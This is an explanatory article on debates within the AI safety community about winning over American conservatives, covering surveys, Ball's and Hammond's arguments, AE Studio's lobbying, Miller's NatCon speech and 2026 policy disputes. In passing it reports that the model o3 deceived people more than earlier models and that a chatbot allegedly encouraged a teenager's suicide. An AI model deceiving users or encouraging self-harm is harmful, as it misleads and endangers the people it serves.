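# Arguments within the AI safety community for courting American conservatives

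## Why AI safety advocates began to debate outreach to the right

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. In American politics, the term usually refers to a community of researchers, advocates and funders who worry mainly about catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, a system that escapes human control or, at the extreme, human extinction. Much of their technical work is on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. Many of them have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, or to the online forum LessWrong. Most lean left. Since 2024, some of them have argued that the community should make a deliberate effort to win over American conservatives, and others have replied that the effort will backfire.

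AI ethics is a separate field from AI safety, and its researchers work mainly on present harms such as bias, discrimination and surveillance. Both groups use the word "safety", but Gage points out in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, that AI safety advocates mean extinction risk by it, while AI ethics researchers mean bias and discrimination. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, finds that people far from the subject think the two groups are friendly allies, which he considers nearly the reverse of the truth. His guest Dean Ball, a policy analyst on the right, recalled that when the AI safety community and the left met during the Biden administration, they mostly came to dislike each other. Ball blames AI ethics people who cannot believe that Silicon Valley is about to build anything important. He is an opponent of theirs,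 but his account does suggest that the alliance many Republicans thought they saw was weak.

### The tech right and the populist right

Conservatives have no single position on AI, and two factions matter most here. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials in Donald Trump's coalition who want fast AI development and little regulation. In Lee's December 2024 interview *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, Ball summarised its members' view that the Democrats had betrayed them. They had gone along with the party's social and economic agenda, and helped to pay for it, on the understanding that the party would leave them alone, and then it stopped doing so. Askonas, a politics professor with good Republican connections, added that venture capitalists had used up the easy profits in business software and moved into far more regulated industries, so they had new reasons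 to care who wrote the rules.

Most of these people come from start-ups and venture capital, which helps to explain how they fit into a party that still wants to punish Google and Facebook. They disagree about regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen opposes practically any regulation of AI as a technology, while Elon Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill to regulate it. Askonas noted that Musk's support could be read as principle or as a way to hamper rivals in California while he built his own AI company in Texas. By late 2026 the faction had a settled programme. According to Gage (2026), in the November edition of *The AI factions*, it believes that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and it wants preemption, meaning one federal law that overrides the states' AI laws.

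The populist right distrusts large technology companies and puts workers, families and national identity first. Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, calls a closely related group the Skeptics and finds them mostly among religious and populist conservatives. They fear that AI will displace American workers, give vast power to a tiny elite and harm children and local communities. Their proposals include limits on minors' use of chatbots and on data centre construction. They are vaguer about jobs, because the obvious remedies make Republicans uncomfortable. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has made opposition to AI a growing part of his political identity, and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah have voiced similar worries.

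Trump leads both factions. In 2025 Ball thought either could still prevail, though he described the president as very pro-AI. The following June, Ehrett (2026) argued in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that Big Tech was now steering the coalition and had misled social conservatives. That September, in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, Smith (2026) still described AI as dividing the right. Anyone who proposes to court conservatives therefore has to say which ones, because American technological supremacy appeals much more to Andreessen's allies than to voters who want a local data centre stopped.

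### A community with almost no conservatives

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, published *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which reports on about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 EAs who do no technical alignment work. Four of the researchers and two of the EAs called themselves conservative, which is 1.6% of the combined group. The company drew on this result that November in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which said that more than 98% of those surveyed identified as something other than conservative.

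Not all the respondents who fell outside the "conservative" category were left-wing, though people who repeat the number can easily lose that distinction. About 80% of the EAs called themselves progressive to some extent, but only about 55% of the alignment researchers did. Many of the rest wrote in their own labels, which AE Studio admits it grouped somewhat crudely under "Other". In the survey's questions on moral values, both groups cared little for tradition, but the alignment researchers leaned towards liberty and the EAs leaned away from it. A libertarian might therefore feel at home among the alignment researchers, while a religious traditionalist probably wouldn't feel at home in either group.

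AE Studio recruited almost everyone by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible response. The percentages describe forum readers who chose to fill in a form, and are little evidence about people such as a Republican staffer who works on AI risk but reads neither site. In a comment on the EA Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic with much larger and wider samples objected that the survey had misjudged which causes EAs favour. The objection was not about politics, but it bears on how well these respondents represent the community. Still, the bias would have to be enormous to overturn the finding that conservatives are rare. If their true share were five times what AE Studio found, it would be 8%.

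### How safety came to look like a Democratic cause

A cause with a left-leaning membership can still be nonpartisan, and Ball puts much of the blame for AI safety becoming partisan on how the Biden administration handled AI. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and it also covered civil rights, privacy and the treatment of workers. Ball told 80,000 Hours that the administration put bias, misinformation and disinformation in the same category as bioweapons and the possible end of the world. He thinks most people in both parties could have agreed on biological and cyber risks, but that including bias and misinformation "sort of poisoned the entire thing". Wiblin granted that the combination made sense as coalition politics but found it intellectually very confusing.

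Ball had made the argument at more length just after the 2024 election, in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* attributes the problem to what Ball calls "everything is everything" liberalism, the habit of using each government action to advance nearly all of the administration's priorities. His main example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The framework sorts AI bias into systemic, statistical and human-cognitive kinds. It also recommends that both developers and companies that only use AI consult environmental groups, civil society organisations and many others about trade-offs involving equity and the planet before they release or adopt a system.

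Ball did not much mind this as voluntary advice. He objected because the administration kept citing the framework in later documents, including the executive order, and because some state bills made it a minimum standard for legal compliance. A technical question about dangerous models had become a cultural question as well. Many Republicans concluded that AI safety was a progressive cause or another attempt at censorship by Big Tech, and Ball judged them "not wholly wrong". Some of these Republicans wanted to disband the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body set up to study and test advanced models.

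In its November post, AE Studio describes the same drift from inside the AI safety community. It complains that the left too often conflated existential risk with bias, and that the right risked dismissing all safety work as "woke AI". As evidence, it mentions a letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures, signed by five Democrats and no Republicans. The company guessed that such a letter would have drawn signatures from both parties six to eight months earlier.

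Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised during the campaign. Ball's diagnosis explains AI safety's bad reputation among Republicans better than it explains the repeal. Trump disliked regulation and wanted to undo Biden's work, which was reason enough to repeal the order however clearly it separated the risks.

Republicans may also have been more indifferent than hostile. In the December 2024 interview with Lee, Askonas guessed that a senior policymaker such as JD Vance would rank China first among the threats from AI, then censorship, then economic effects, and perhaps some others before safety. He said existential risk was not a very compelling reason to do anything in Washington. If Askonas was right, separating bioweapons from bias would have removed an irritant without creating much demand for safety policy, and someone would still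 have had to persuade Republicans that the danger was real.

The election made that task urgent. AE Studio wrote in its post that Trump might well be president when AGI (AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all mental work) arrived, and that anyone who cared about alignment had to plan for that, whatever their politics.

### Ball, Hammond and the Foundation for American Innovation

Much of the case for outreach came from Ball and the economist Samuel Hammond. Each published an essay around the 2024 election arguing that the people most alarmed about AI could find a better home on the right than on the left. Both have worked at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), where Askonas is also a senior fellow. FAI's *Job Listing* (2025) describes the think tank as a nonprofit founded in 2014 with a politics of "builders, hackers, and founders", which places it nearer to the tech right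 than to Hawley.

Hammond is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and directs its work on AI. FAI's profile *Samuel Hammond* (2026) lists earlier posts as director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, and as an economist for the Canadian government. Ball began writing on AI at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and spent five months in the White House in 2025. There, according to his own *Biography*, he was the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy for the technology. He then joined FAI.

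Ball moved again in July 2026, to OpenAI, but kept a tie to the Foundation for American Innovation, according to the think tank's announcement, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that his new team would help shape the company's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance. His essay and his criticism of Biden predate that job, but he now writes as an employee of a company with a great deal at stake in AI policy.

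Ball and Hammond stand partly outside the community they advise. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he puts the chance of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, at 80 to 90% within twenty years, an estimate that would sound normal on LessWrong. But he thinks a model is unlikely to turn against humanity on its own, and he opposes most of the regulation the community has proposed. Hammond's background is in economics and social policy. Within the community, Ball advises METR, which evaluates advanced models, and Hammond is a mentor at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists developing conservative and centre-right AI talent among the projects his students can take up.

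The two worlds also have financial ties. Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $552,500 to FAI for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". Ball's views on regulation make it hard to believe that the funder bought agreement, though a suspicious conservative could call the grant a left-leaning movement buying a voice on the right.

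The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) also runs the *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, an eight-week, part-time course for conservative policy professionals in Washington, with a $1,500 stipend. Its first cohort finished in July 2025. Fellows have come from the offices of Senators Hawley, Cynthia Lummis and Todd Young, the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, the Heritage Foundation and the Executive Office of the President. FAI has renamed the course the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* for winter 2027. The syllabus covers national security, energy, competition with China and the labour market. One heading combines safety and family and covers AI's effect on children. Loss of control has no heading of its own, though it may come up in the general overview.

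### Three meanings of "courting conservatives"

People on both sides of the debate use "courting conservatives" to mean three different activities: reframing AI safety, recruiting conservatives as messengers, and backing a party or faction.

Changing the framing means choosing which values and concerns to stress when presenting the same risk to a given audience. AE Studio did this when it talked to Republican lawmakers about Chinese theft of American AI secrets and about keeping AGI under American control. In principle only the emphasis changes, but in practice the policy often does too. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a post on the EA Forum, limited what new projects should ask for, advising them at the very least to avoid proposals explicitly counter to US security and economic interests. *Making a conservative case for alignment* also said that a conservative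 approach need not slow AI progress, and it preferred heavy research spending to restrictive regulation. An advocate who believes that only a slowdown will prevent disaster would see this as a different policy.

AE Studio reported that Republican policymakers became more engaged once someone they regarded as one of their own explained the technology. It asked for more "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" and warned others against feigning allegiance. The FAI fellowship produces people who could do this, but they may not deliver the message the AI safety community had in mind, because genuine conservatives have their own convictions about regulation, as Ball does.

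Backing a party or faction means helping it win with money, endorsements or votes, or tying the cause to its programme. Hammond called his 2024 essay "The EA case for Trump 2024", and Ball thinks the title made many readers misread the argument. But political spending does not always mean choosing a side. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of the Public First network, which, according to Gage, has one vehicle to support Democrats who favour AI safety rules and another to support Republicans.

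## The case that Republican government suits AI safety

Hammond published "The EA case for Trump 2024" shortly before the presidential election. Much of it covers drug development, housing and business investment, where he expected Trump to do more than Kamala Harris. But he thought AGI might matter more than all of these, because it could arrive during the next president's term.

### Hammond's argument from party structure

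Hammond's argument starts from the fact that the risks from AGI were still mostly theoretical. Once a technology has hurt people, the victims organise and politicians respond to them. Harms that have not happened yet have no such lobby, so a government preparing for them has to reason from general ideas. Hammond inferred that the party more attached to ideas would prepare better.

Hammond's case for the Republican Party drew on *Asymmetric Politics*, a book by the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins. They describe the Democrats as a "coalition of social groups" whose leaders promise each group specific government action, and the Republican Party as a "vehicle for an ideological movement" whose leaders win support by professing loyalty to broad values. Hammond concluded that Democratic AI policy would follow the wishes of the party's groups. It would drift towards concerns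 about bias and discrimination, and established interests would resist the institutional reforms that powerful AI would require. He asked whether readers would entrust humanity's future to Randi Weingarten, who leads a large teachers' union. He thought Republicans would be freer to choose the best policy, provided that someone could reconcile it with conservative principles.

Hammond's main example was Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, which he credited with directly saving about 140,000 American lives. No lobby had asked Trump to prepare for a pandemic. In September 2019, before Covid-19 emerged, White House economists reported that producing vaccines faster would prevent more infections than making them more effective. Trump signed an order on influenza vaccines that month, and Warp Speed later built on its framework. Hammond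 also cited a precedent for cooperation. During Trump's first term, conservative lawyers in the health department and an advocacy group with ties to EA together made it easier to donate a kidney.

Warp Speed shows that Republican officials can think ahead about a danger nobody has felt yet, but it is weaker evidence about AI. The economists wanted to remove obstacles for private companies, which their principles already favoured. If AI required slowing companies down, the same principles would weigh against doing so. The programme itself also began only after the pandemic had arrived.

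Hammond sat on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for the next Republican administration. He reported that the people preparing to govern took AGI and its risks seriously. Trump had called "super-duper AI" alarming, though the prospect of China building it first alarmed him more.

### Ball's more cautious version

Ball's post-election essay in Hyperdimensional adopted this account of the parties but made more modest claims. He wrote that nothing in it was a prediction, and he expected Trump's AI policy as a whole to be sceptical of regulation. He described how a Republican administration could study major risks, test for them and, if necessary, reduce them. He regarded catastrophic risk as a scientific concern that did not yet justify strict rules. He suggested that Republicans might hire good technical people, let them do their work and form partnerships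 with the leading AI companies.

This case would appeal a good deal to someone who believes that alignment mainly needs more research, but very little to someone who believes that companies will race ahead until a law stops them.

Ball also explained how the idea might reach the president. Trump could read polls, he was close to Elon Musk, and his daughter Ivanka had promoted *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner about the approach of AGI. The AI safety movement would have to do the rest by compromising and forming alliances on particular issues. Ball left open whether a movement that sympathised with the left could do that.

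By September 2025 he had worked in the White House and left. In a change from his earlier case, he now told 80,000 Hours that "doomers", the people most convinced that AI will end in catastrophe, were more at home on the right than on the left. He argued that an advocate who wants to persuade Democrats has to make the teachers' union case for doom, then the civil rights case, then the environmental one. Democrats also look to universities for confirmation, and academics mostly don't believe in AGI. Republicans, having decided that the left had captured such institutions, had built their own networks online, where they were more willing to listen to someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone.

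Ball did not extend this to the more technocratic kind of AI safety. He doubted that Republicans were the natural supporters of bills like SB 53, a California measure that makes the largest developers disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. He thought they were likelier to support movements to pause or stop AI. Ball himself supports SB 53 and opposes a pause, and he stressed that he was describing the politics without endorsing them. Still, this view fits poorly with his essay from a year earlier, in 2024, which recommended Republicans for focused technical work on major risks.

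### How AE Studio approached Republican lawmakers

For some months before the election, AE Studio tried persuasion in talks with representatives of the House task force on AI, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers. It described its method in *Making a conservative case for alignment*.

The company first explained that developers do not fully understand what happens inside their own models, and it introduced scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. It then gave examples of weak security at major AI laboratories and described Chinese theft of their intellectual property. It held back specific proposals because people needed time to absorb how much AGI might change. AE Studio says that once they had, they began to suggest measures themselves, such as more money for the US AI Safety Institute and a role for the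 Pentagon in preparing for AGI.

AE Studio proposed a joint public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would fund many unconventional approaches to alignment in the hope that a few would succeed. It presented this as a way to keep America ahead. It argued that an AGI outside anyone's control would threaten American sovereignty as much as one built in China.

AE Studio has an interest in that answer, since a large federal programme could benefit the company. It disclosed this in a footnote, explaining that it had at first been reluctant to lobby for neglected approaches to alignment because it works on them itself. Others advised it to be more direct, and it was glad to have taken the advice. The account of the meetings also comes from AE Studio, which was doing the persuading, and it describes interest and suggestions from the people it met, not votes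 for funding.

Much of the pitch depends on what AE Studio calls a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the money, time or performance that developers give up to make a system safe. If the tax is negative, the techniques that make a system do what people intend also make it more capable, so a company or country gains by using them. AE Studio admitted that many of its ideas were much more plausible if such techniques were found. It thought a Republican government would not tolerate a significant positive tax.

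This makes the proposal easier to sell, but companies already have their own reasons to adopt a technique that improves their products. Government matters most when safety measures would make a careful company lose ground to a careless one. In that case, AE Studio expected Republicans to choose the more capable system, so its strategy depends on research removing the need to choose between safety and capability.

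### Trump and the generic Republican

Readers of the EA Forum were hostile to Hammond's essay. One of the more sympathetic critics wrote that it read like a case for Mitt Romney, the Republican nominee in 2012, or for a generic Republican. Trump had pulled the party away from many of the policies Hammond praised, such as those on trade and immigration. Several readers objected that the essay left out Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election.

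Hammond had asked readers to set character aside and compare likely results. The critics answered that character affects results, especially in a crisis, when a president has to improvise and other people need to know whether he will keep his word. One critic added that Hammond should have given more weight to the damage Trump might do to institutions, since Hammond himself had written that humanity's ability to survive rare disasters depends largely on their competence.

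Trump's defenders on the forum replied that he thought for himself, delegated decisions and was willing to defy his own party and donors. That may be a reason to vote for him, but it weakens an argument based on party structure. If the president is free to ignore his party's beliefs, they are a poor guide to what his government will do about AI.

### The objection about a race with China

Hammond's essay ended on national security. He wrote that if the first country to build AGI had even a modest chance of gaining a decisive advantage over its rivals, that country had to be the United States. AE Studio found that this theme worked well on Republican policymakers, and its effectiveness worries critics. One reader of Hammond's essay thought that effective altruists had probably done their greatest harm by persuading would-be AI laboratories that they had to build dangerous systems before someone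 worse did. He expected them to do their greatest future harm by persuading governments of the same thing, and thought better cybersecurity and a more cooperative message would be safer.

A commenter on *Making a conservative case for alignment* illustrated the objection with a dialogue about two drivers playing Chicken. One of them is confident that he can turn in time, because steering is only an engineering problem. His friend replies that the contest will tempt each driver to wait a little longer, until there is almost no time left to turn. In the same way, a government might sincerely plan to solve alignment first but keep putting off slowing down. The commenter added that China had shown no interest in racing.

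The dialogue was a response to an earlier comment that being tough on China does not rule out signing agreements with it. Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and Trump's first administration brokered the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. A Republican president could sign a treaty on AI if it clearly served American interests and each side could verify the other's compliance. A third reader found both precedents irrelevant because Reagan dealt with a Soviet Union that was liberalising and close to collapse, and the Accords brought American partners together against a common adversary. Reagan's record shows that a hawk can make a deal, but the objection is about how talk of a race affects both countries before negotiations begin.

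Ball gave 80,000 Hours a better reason for hope, which was Trump himself. He thought Trump might be the most dovish president on China that America would have for some time, and more willing than Biden to make a deal. Ball suggested that the two governments start by regularly discussing what their models could do and how each side tested them. He also criticised Americans who talk about winning permanent hegemony through AI. He thought China's leaders did not yet take AGI very seriously, and might react dangerously if they came to believe in it late and found themselves far behind.

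The two strategies conflict. AE Studio's message persuades officials because they fear China, while Ball is counting on a president who wants to make a deal with China. An advocate who persuades the officials could make them less willing to accept Trump's deal.

Hammond faced the objection in 2025 in *The Narrow Path*, an interview on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, which is usually more critical of technology companies than he is. He first recommended doing whatever it takes to keep the United States and its allies ahead, through energy, export controls on chips and the models themselves. Aza Raskin, one of the hosts, said that this assumed people could control what they were racing to build. Hammond questioned Raskin's concern, saying that the largest language models had in some ways become easier to control over the previous two or three years, and that he worried more about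 what happens when everyone has powerful AI that does exactly as it is told.

Much of the disagreement about the race is over whether engineers can keep control of advanced systems with ordinary effort. If they can, it matters a great deal who builds them first; otherwise, the winner loses along with everyone else. Raskin pointed out that a recent model, o3, deceived people more than its predecessors had, and Hammond replied that he did not think such problems were insurmountable.

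### Hammond's predictions after three months

*Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, an April 2025 essay on the EA Forum, compared Hammond's case and two others with what had happened since. Hammond had claimed that AI safety was not really a partisan issue, and had linked to an AI Policy Institute poll in which 69% of voters, including 64% of Republicans, supported Biden's executive order. Trump repealed that order at once. Within days he also celebrated Stargate, a huge private investment in data centres, and signed his own order about keeping AI free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

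The poll showing Republican approval of Biden's order may have been right about voters. In May 2026, *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities* (Cochrane, 2026) reported an Institute for Family Studies survey in which 82% of Americans and 90% of Trump voters favoured mandatory safety testing. But saying yes to a question about testing is easy and does not show how much a voter cares about it. Trump lost little by disappointing Republicans who had told a pollster they approved of the order.

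The review found Hammond's arguments rather unspecific, though it granted that he had got the focus on China that he wanted. More broadly, it criticized him and the others for attributing too much to the Republican Party's history and too little to Trump as an individual. Hammond conceded that most results so far had come from the "left tail", the bad end of the range he had expected, but his official position was "too soon to tell".

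In his conversation with the Center for Humane Technology, he was still ambivalent about the administration. He called DOGE, Musk's project to shrink and modernise the federal government, a "huge mixed bag". He wanted more rigorous oversight of AI laboratories and more safety rules for powerful systems, but he wanted government to sweep away old regulations in most other industries. He also proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He thought a secret federal laboratory to build AGI would be dangerous, and slower than leaving the work to companies. His think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, launched an advocacy arm for energy and AI policy in March 2026, according to its *quarterly update q1 2026* (2026).

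### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the events of 2026

Ball lost patience sooner. In March 2026 he published *Clawed* in Hyperdimensional, about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract for classified work barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to control weapons that select and kill targets without human involvement. The Trump administration accepted those terms when it expanded the contract in July 2025, then decided that private companies should not limit what the military does with their technology.

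Ball thought the administration had a point and could reasonably have cancelled the contract. Instead, Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label otherwise reserved for companies under a foreign adversary's control. He also said he would forbid military contractors from doing any business with the company. Ball called this an attempt at "corporate murder" and an attack on private property, a principle conservatives had traditionally held especially dear. The official order was much narrower. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, still considered it illegal but did not expect it to be very disruptive.

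The episode counts against Hammond's theory in two ways. His case depended on Republicans governing by principle, but Ball, a former Trump official who had drafted the administration's AI strategy, accused them of violating one of their oldest principles. Hammond had also reported that Trump's advisers took AGI seriously, but Ball wrote that the administration regarded AI as a "normal" technology whose progress had begun to level off in the summer of 2025.

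Ball kept his views on catastrophic risk. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that markets and lawsuits handle rare disasters badly, so government should concentrate on them. He wanted any federal standard to include disclosure rules like those in SB 53, and could imagine independent audits if the dangers grew. But he wanted advanced AI to stay in private hands, and the dispute had given him a new reason to distrust government control.

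In May the Trump administration changed direction. The conservative Civitas Institute describes the administration's earlier position as fiercely accelerationist. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials were now considering a formal government review of new models, possibly similar to Britain's. Cochrane attributed the harder line to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model believed to have found thousands of security flaws in critical digital infrastructure.

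In 2024 a Trump defender on the EA Forum had predicted that much of the good in Biden's order would come back after Trump scrapped it, and a critic had dismissed this as wishful thinking. The defender now looked closer to the truth, but Hammond's theory would not have predicted how the change came about. The government discounted the danger while it was theoretical because of Republican ideas about growth and regulation, and officials reconsidered when a model began finding vulnerabilities in real systems.

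The administration's new seriousness about AI soon became entangled with its old quarrel with Anthropic. In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (June 2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, described a "vibe shift" in the administration, whose first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The power to review new models before release would give officials with that priority another way to pursue it.

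## The case for joining populist and religious conservatives

Hammond and AE Studio addressed officials who want America to win the race to build advanced AI. Other advocates have looked to conservatives who dislike the AI industry and would be glad to see it lose. Ball thought "doomers" would feel at home among these conservatives, who include pastors, family policy groups and the audience of Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts the podcast *War Room*. They already distrust the companies, but most do so for reasons other than extinction, and advocates have to decide whether that matters.

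### Miller's speech at NatCon

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, is an effective altruist and a conservative. In September 2025 he spoke in Washington at the National Conservatism conference, or NatCon, the annual meeting of a movement centred on nation, religion and tradition. About 1,200 people had registered, including many administration staff. He told the audience that superintelligence was "a false god" that would ruin five things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He then posted the text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

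He dealt with survival quickly. He said that nobody understands how the largest models work or how to align them with human interests, and that the heads of the main AI companies have warned of extinction. He put the chance of doom at well over 50%. But he had noticed that many people "seem weirdly unconcerned" by extinction because it strikes them as speculative or distant, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived and the industry got the future it hoped for. This also made his argument harder to dismiss, because a listener who trusts engineers to keep control, as Hammond largely does, still has to answer the other four points.

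On education, Miller began with students who use AI to cheat, which had led him to return to pencil-and-paper tests. He then imagined a superintelligent tutor for every child and asked whose values the companies would give it. AI safety researchers also worry about the power of whoever sets an advanced system's values. Miller presented this worry as a question of who raises American children, and predicted that the tutors would teach "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values".

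Miller said the administration wanted strong borders against foreigners but was leaving its "digital borders" open to alien intelligences that could copy themselves by the billion, would never assimilate and would take every job. AI would take any new jobs too, because it would learn them faster than people could. AI executives propose to support everyone through a vast welfare state, and Miller asked how long they would keep paying for it. The worry is that people who depend entirely on a few companies have little power over them. He said the result would be the end of the family as an economic unit, with husbands no longer breadwinners and every child a ward of the state.

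On marriage, Miller predicted that artificial companions would become so attentive that no human partner could compete. He said he advises Keeper, a start-up that uses AI to match people who want marriage and children, and had no objection to narrow tools like it. On religion, he accused developers of filling "a god-shaped hole in their souls" by building a "sand-god" out of silicon. A secular safety researcher might call it reckless to create something far more powerful than humanity and trust it to be kind, while Miller, speaking to a mostly Christian audience, could call it idolatry.

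He wanted an immediate worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Of his five arguments, only those about survival, work and religion count against superintelligence regardless of its design. The other two could largely be answered without a halt. A tutor with conservative values would address much of his complaint about education, and a ban on AI girlfriends would address much of his complaint about marriage.

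Miller also rejected the argument that had worked best for AE Studio. He said that America and China were "racing off a cliff", and that neither government would want to cheat on a ban once both understood this. Until then, he wanted a campaign to stigmatise the people building superintelligence as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation".

### The dispute on LessWrong

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong commenter, had expected to like the speech, because he thought it was a good idea to talk to conservatives in terms they value. But he found much of it was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community itself". Miller had listed "Rationalists", the usual name for LessWrong's community, among the people who treat superintelligence as a saviour. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to discount the views of those who had done the most work on technical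 safety and governance.

Miller held his position. He replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma, that technical safety work often helps companies look responsible while they carry on, and that much of the community was naive about the industry. He and Sotala disagree about strategy as well as tone. If Miller is right that technical work will not slow anything down, his allies lose little by ignoring the people who do it. But any law on testing needs people who can design the tests, and Sotala's objection applies to them.

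A reader on the EA Forum asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to transcend human limits, and thought it would be manipulative to pretend. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and now called himself agnostic. He said he had no objection to modest genetic selection, but thought transhumanism had turned into contempt for humanity as it is. He is a genuine conservative, as AE Studio had asked messengers to be, but he was not a believer defending his own faith.

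Commenters on an earlier LessWrong thread about press coverage of the conference had different doubts. One thought that many of the complaints at NatCon were about AI being too "woke", which companies could fix without making it any safer. Musk's chatbot, Grok, was already an attempt to do so. The commenter also thought that Trump's movement was more loyal to him than to any principle, so most of these allies would disappear if Trump told them AI was good. He would have trusted the Catholic Church more, because he expected its concern for human dignity to last. Another commenter doubted that nationalists, some of whom want to leave the United Nations, would ever support global controls on computing power.

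Others replied that an ally does not have to be a friend, and one pointed to America's alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Another said he did not need conservatives to help with technical safety and would be happy if they supported "stop building AGI" for whatever reason. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants a ban, but less useful to someone who expects advanced AI to arrive anyway and wants it built carefully.

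The prediction that the right would follow Trump has proved only partly true. He repeatedly sided with the industry, but Bannon and other prominent supporters kept criticising his AI policy in public. Bannon complained at NatCon that people in Silicon Valley whose loyalty to the country he doubted would be making decisions for Americans, and a chatbot with conservative opinions would not resolve that complaint.

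### Children, faith and Big Tech

Few conservatives who distrust AI start from Miller's conclusion. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the movement's concerns fall into "two big buckets", immediate harms and existential threats. The concerns about immediate harms mainly involve children. In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine told Congress about their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had taken his own life that April. They are suing OpenAI and say its chatbot encouraged him.

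Michael Toscano, who works on technology at the conservative Institute for Family Studies, centres his argument about AI on the family. At NatCon he said that the government, in arguing for speed to beat China and grow the economy, was asking parents to give up a happier future for their children and grandchildren. He also suggested that conservatives draw on labour unions' experience with new technology. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the president's chief AI adviser, calling him a representative of Big Tech whose interests conflicted with those of Trump's voters.

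The religious arguments are less uniform, and not all of them favor a halt. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the evangelical objection concerns "man's place in the cosmos," since evangelicals believe that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, a writer who has covered AI for *War Room*, called the project one of the most blasphemous anyone could undertake. But a group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, not slow down.

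These groups and the AI safety community can agree on a good deal. In March 2026 the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute, which works on extinction risk. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the union whose leader Hammond had cited as a reason to prefer Republicans. The policy analyst Anton Leicht distrusts alliances this broad. A statement of principles commits its signatories to little, but in September the Institute for Family Studies also signed a much more specific letter to Senate leaders, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published. The signatories asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits of advanced models, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further.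 They cited "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", so a conservative family group has now endorsed the AI safety community's central claim.

In the same letter, the signatories described extra rules on children's chatbots as worthy of attention but left them out of their minimum demands. A family group might well put those rules first. Age checks and limits on AI companions protect children, but would do nothing about a model that can help design a bioweapon, especially one that a company uses only internally. Rules that make companies test their products and answer for the damage they cause could address both concerns, depending on what the law requires them to test for.

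### The Senate vote on state AI laws

The alliance's clearest success came before Miller's speech. In 2025 the House passed Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Few people had noticed the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she would have voted no if she had known about it.

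Woolf describes opposition to the moratorium from across the political spectrum, from Bernie Sanders and union leaders to Bannon. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that it would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children, when the legislature could not act again for two years. She still wanted Texas to regulate lightly. In a letter to congressional leaders, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors supported "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" but would not accept losing their power to protect their citizens.

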